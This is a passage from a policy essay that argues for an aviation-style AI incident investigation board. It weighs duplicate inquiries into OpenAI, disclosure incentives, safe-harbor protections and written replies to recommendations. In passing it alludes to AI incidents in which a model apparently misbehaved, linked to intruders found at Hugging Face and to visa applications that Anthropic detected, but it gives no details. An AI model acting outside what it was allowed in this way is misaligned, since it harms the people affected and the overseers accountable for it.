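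Another objection is that plenty of people already investigate AI companies, and one more investigator would put more demands on the same engineers, who would otherwise be fixing the problem. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). After the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and gave the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Blumenthal and Casar also sent letters.

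The Tempe crash also had several investigators, including the police and two county prosecutors. The police and prosecutors mostly wanted to know whether someone had committed a crime, and only the NTSB examined in detail how Uber had managed its tests. State attorneys general and senators have their own reasons to investigate, and none has to publish a technical explanation of why a model misbehaved. The overlapping letters to OpenAI suggest that nobody had a reliable way to get the answers. A board could reduce the duplication if Congress let other agencies use its technical findings, though companies would then be less open with the board.

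The most serious objection is that investigations might discourage disclosure. A good incident report includes what failed and when engineers knew about it, and Hoefer points out that the same facts are valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Hugging Face would have found the intruders whatever OpenAI did, but Anthropic discovered the visa applications itself and reported them. If disclosure leads to lawsuits, the next company in Anthropic's position may look less hard for misbehaviour or write less down.

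Aviation separates reporting from liability. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add this principle and independent investigators to the EU's AI rules. It also warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" schemes to protect companies that report early and candidly.

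Such protection can be narrow. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, but it does not make the underlying facts secret, so an injured person can still sue and ask for the company's logs. An AI law could protect near-miss reports in the same way without excusing the conduct they describe. It should not protect false reports, such as the one for which federal prosecutors charged Cruise. It should cover individual employees as well as companies, because an engineer who made a mistake will often know more about an AI incident than any executive. Vasquez had no such protection in Tempe.

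The governments the NTSB addressed largely ignored it, and the same might happen to another board even if it has good evidence. The 2025 proposal would avoid this by giving the agency a role in changing developers' procedures. But an agency that approves safety procedures may later have to investigate their failure, and companies would have more reason to be careful about what they tell it. Congress could keep the roles separate with a weaker power, by requiring AI developers to answer recommendations in writing, as the US Department of Transportation already must for the NTSB's, and publishing their replies. OpenAI, for example, could then refuse a recommendation to keep copies of its retired models, but it would have to explain why in public.
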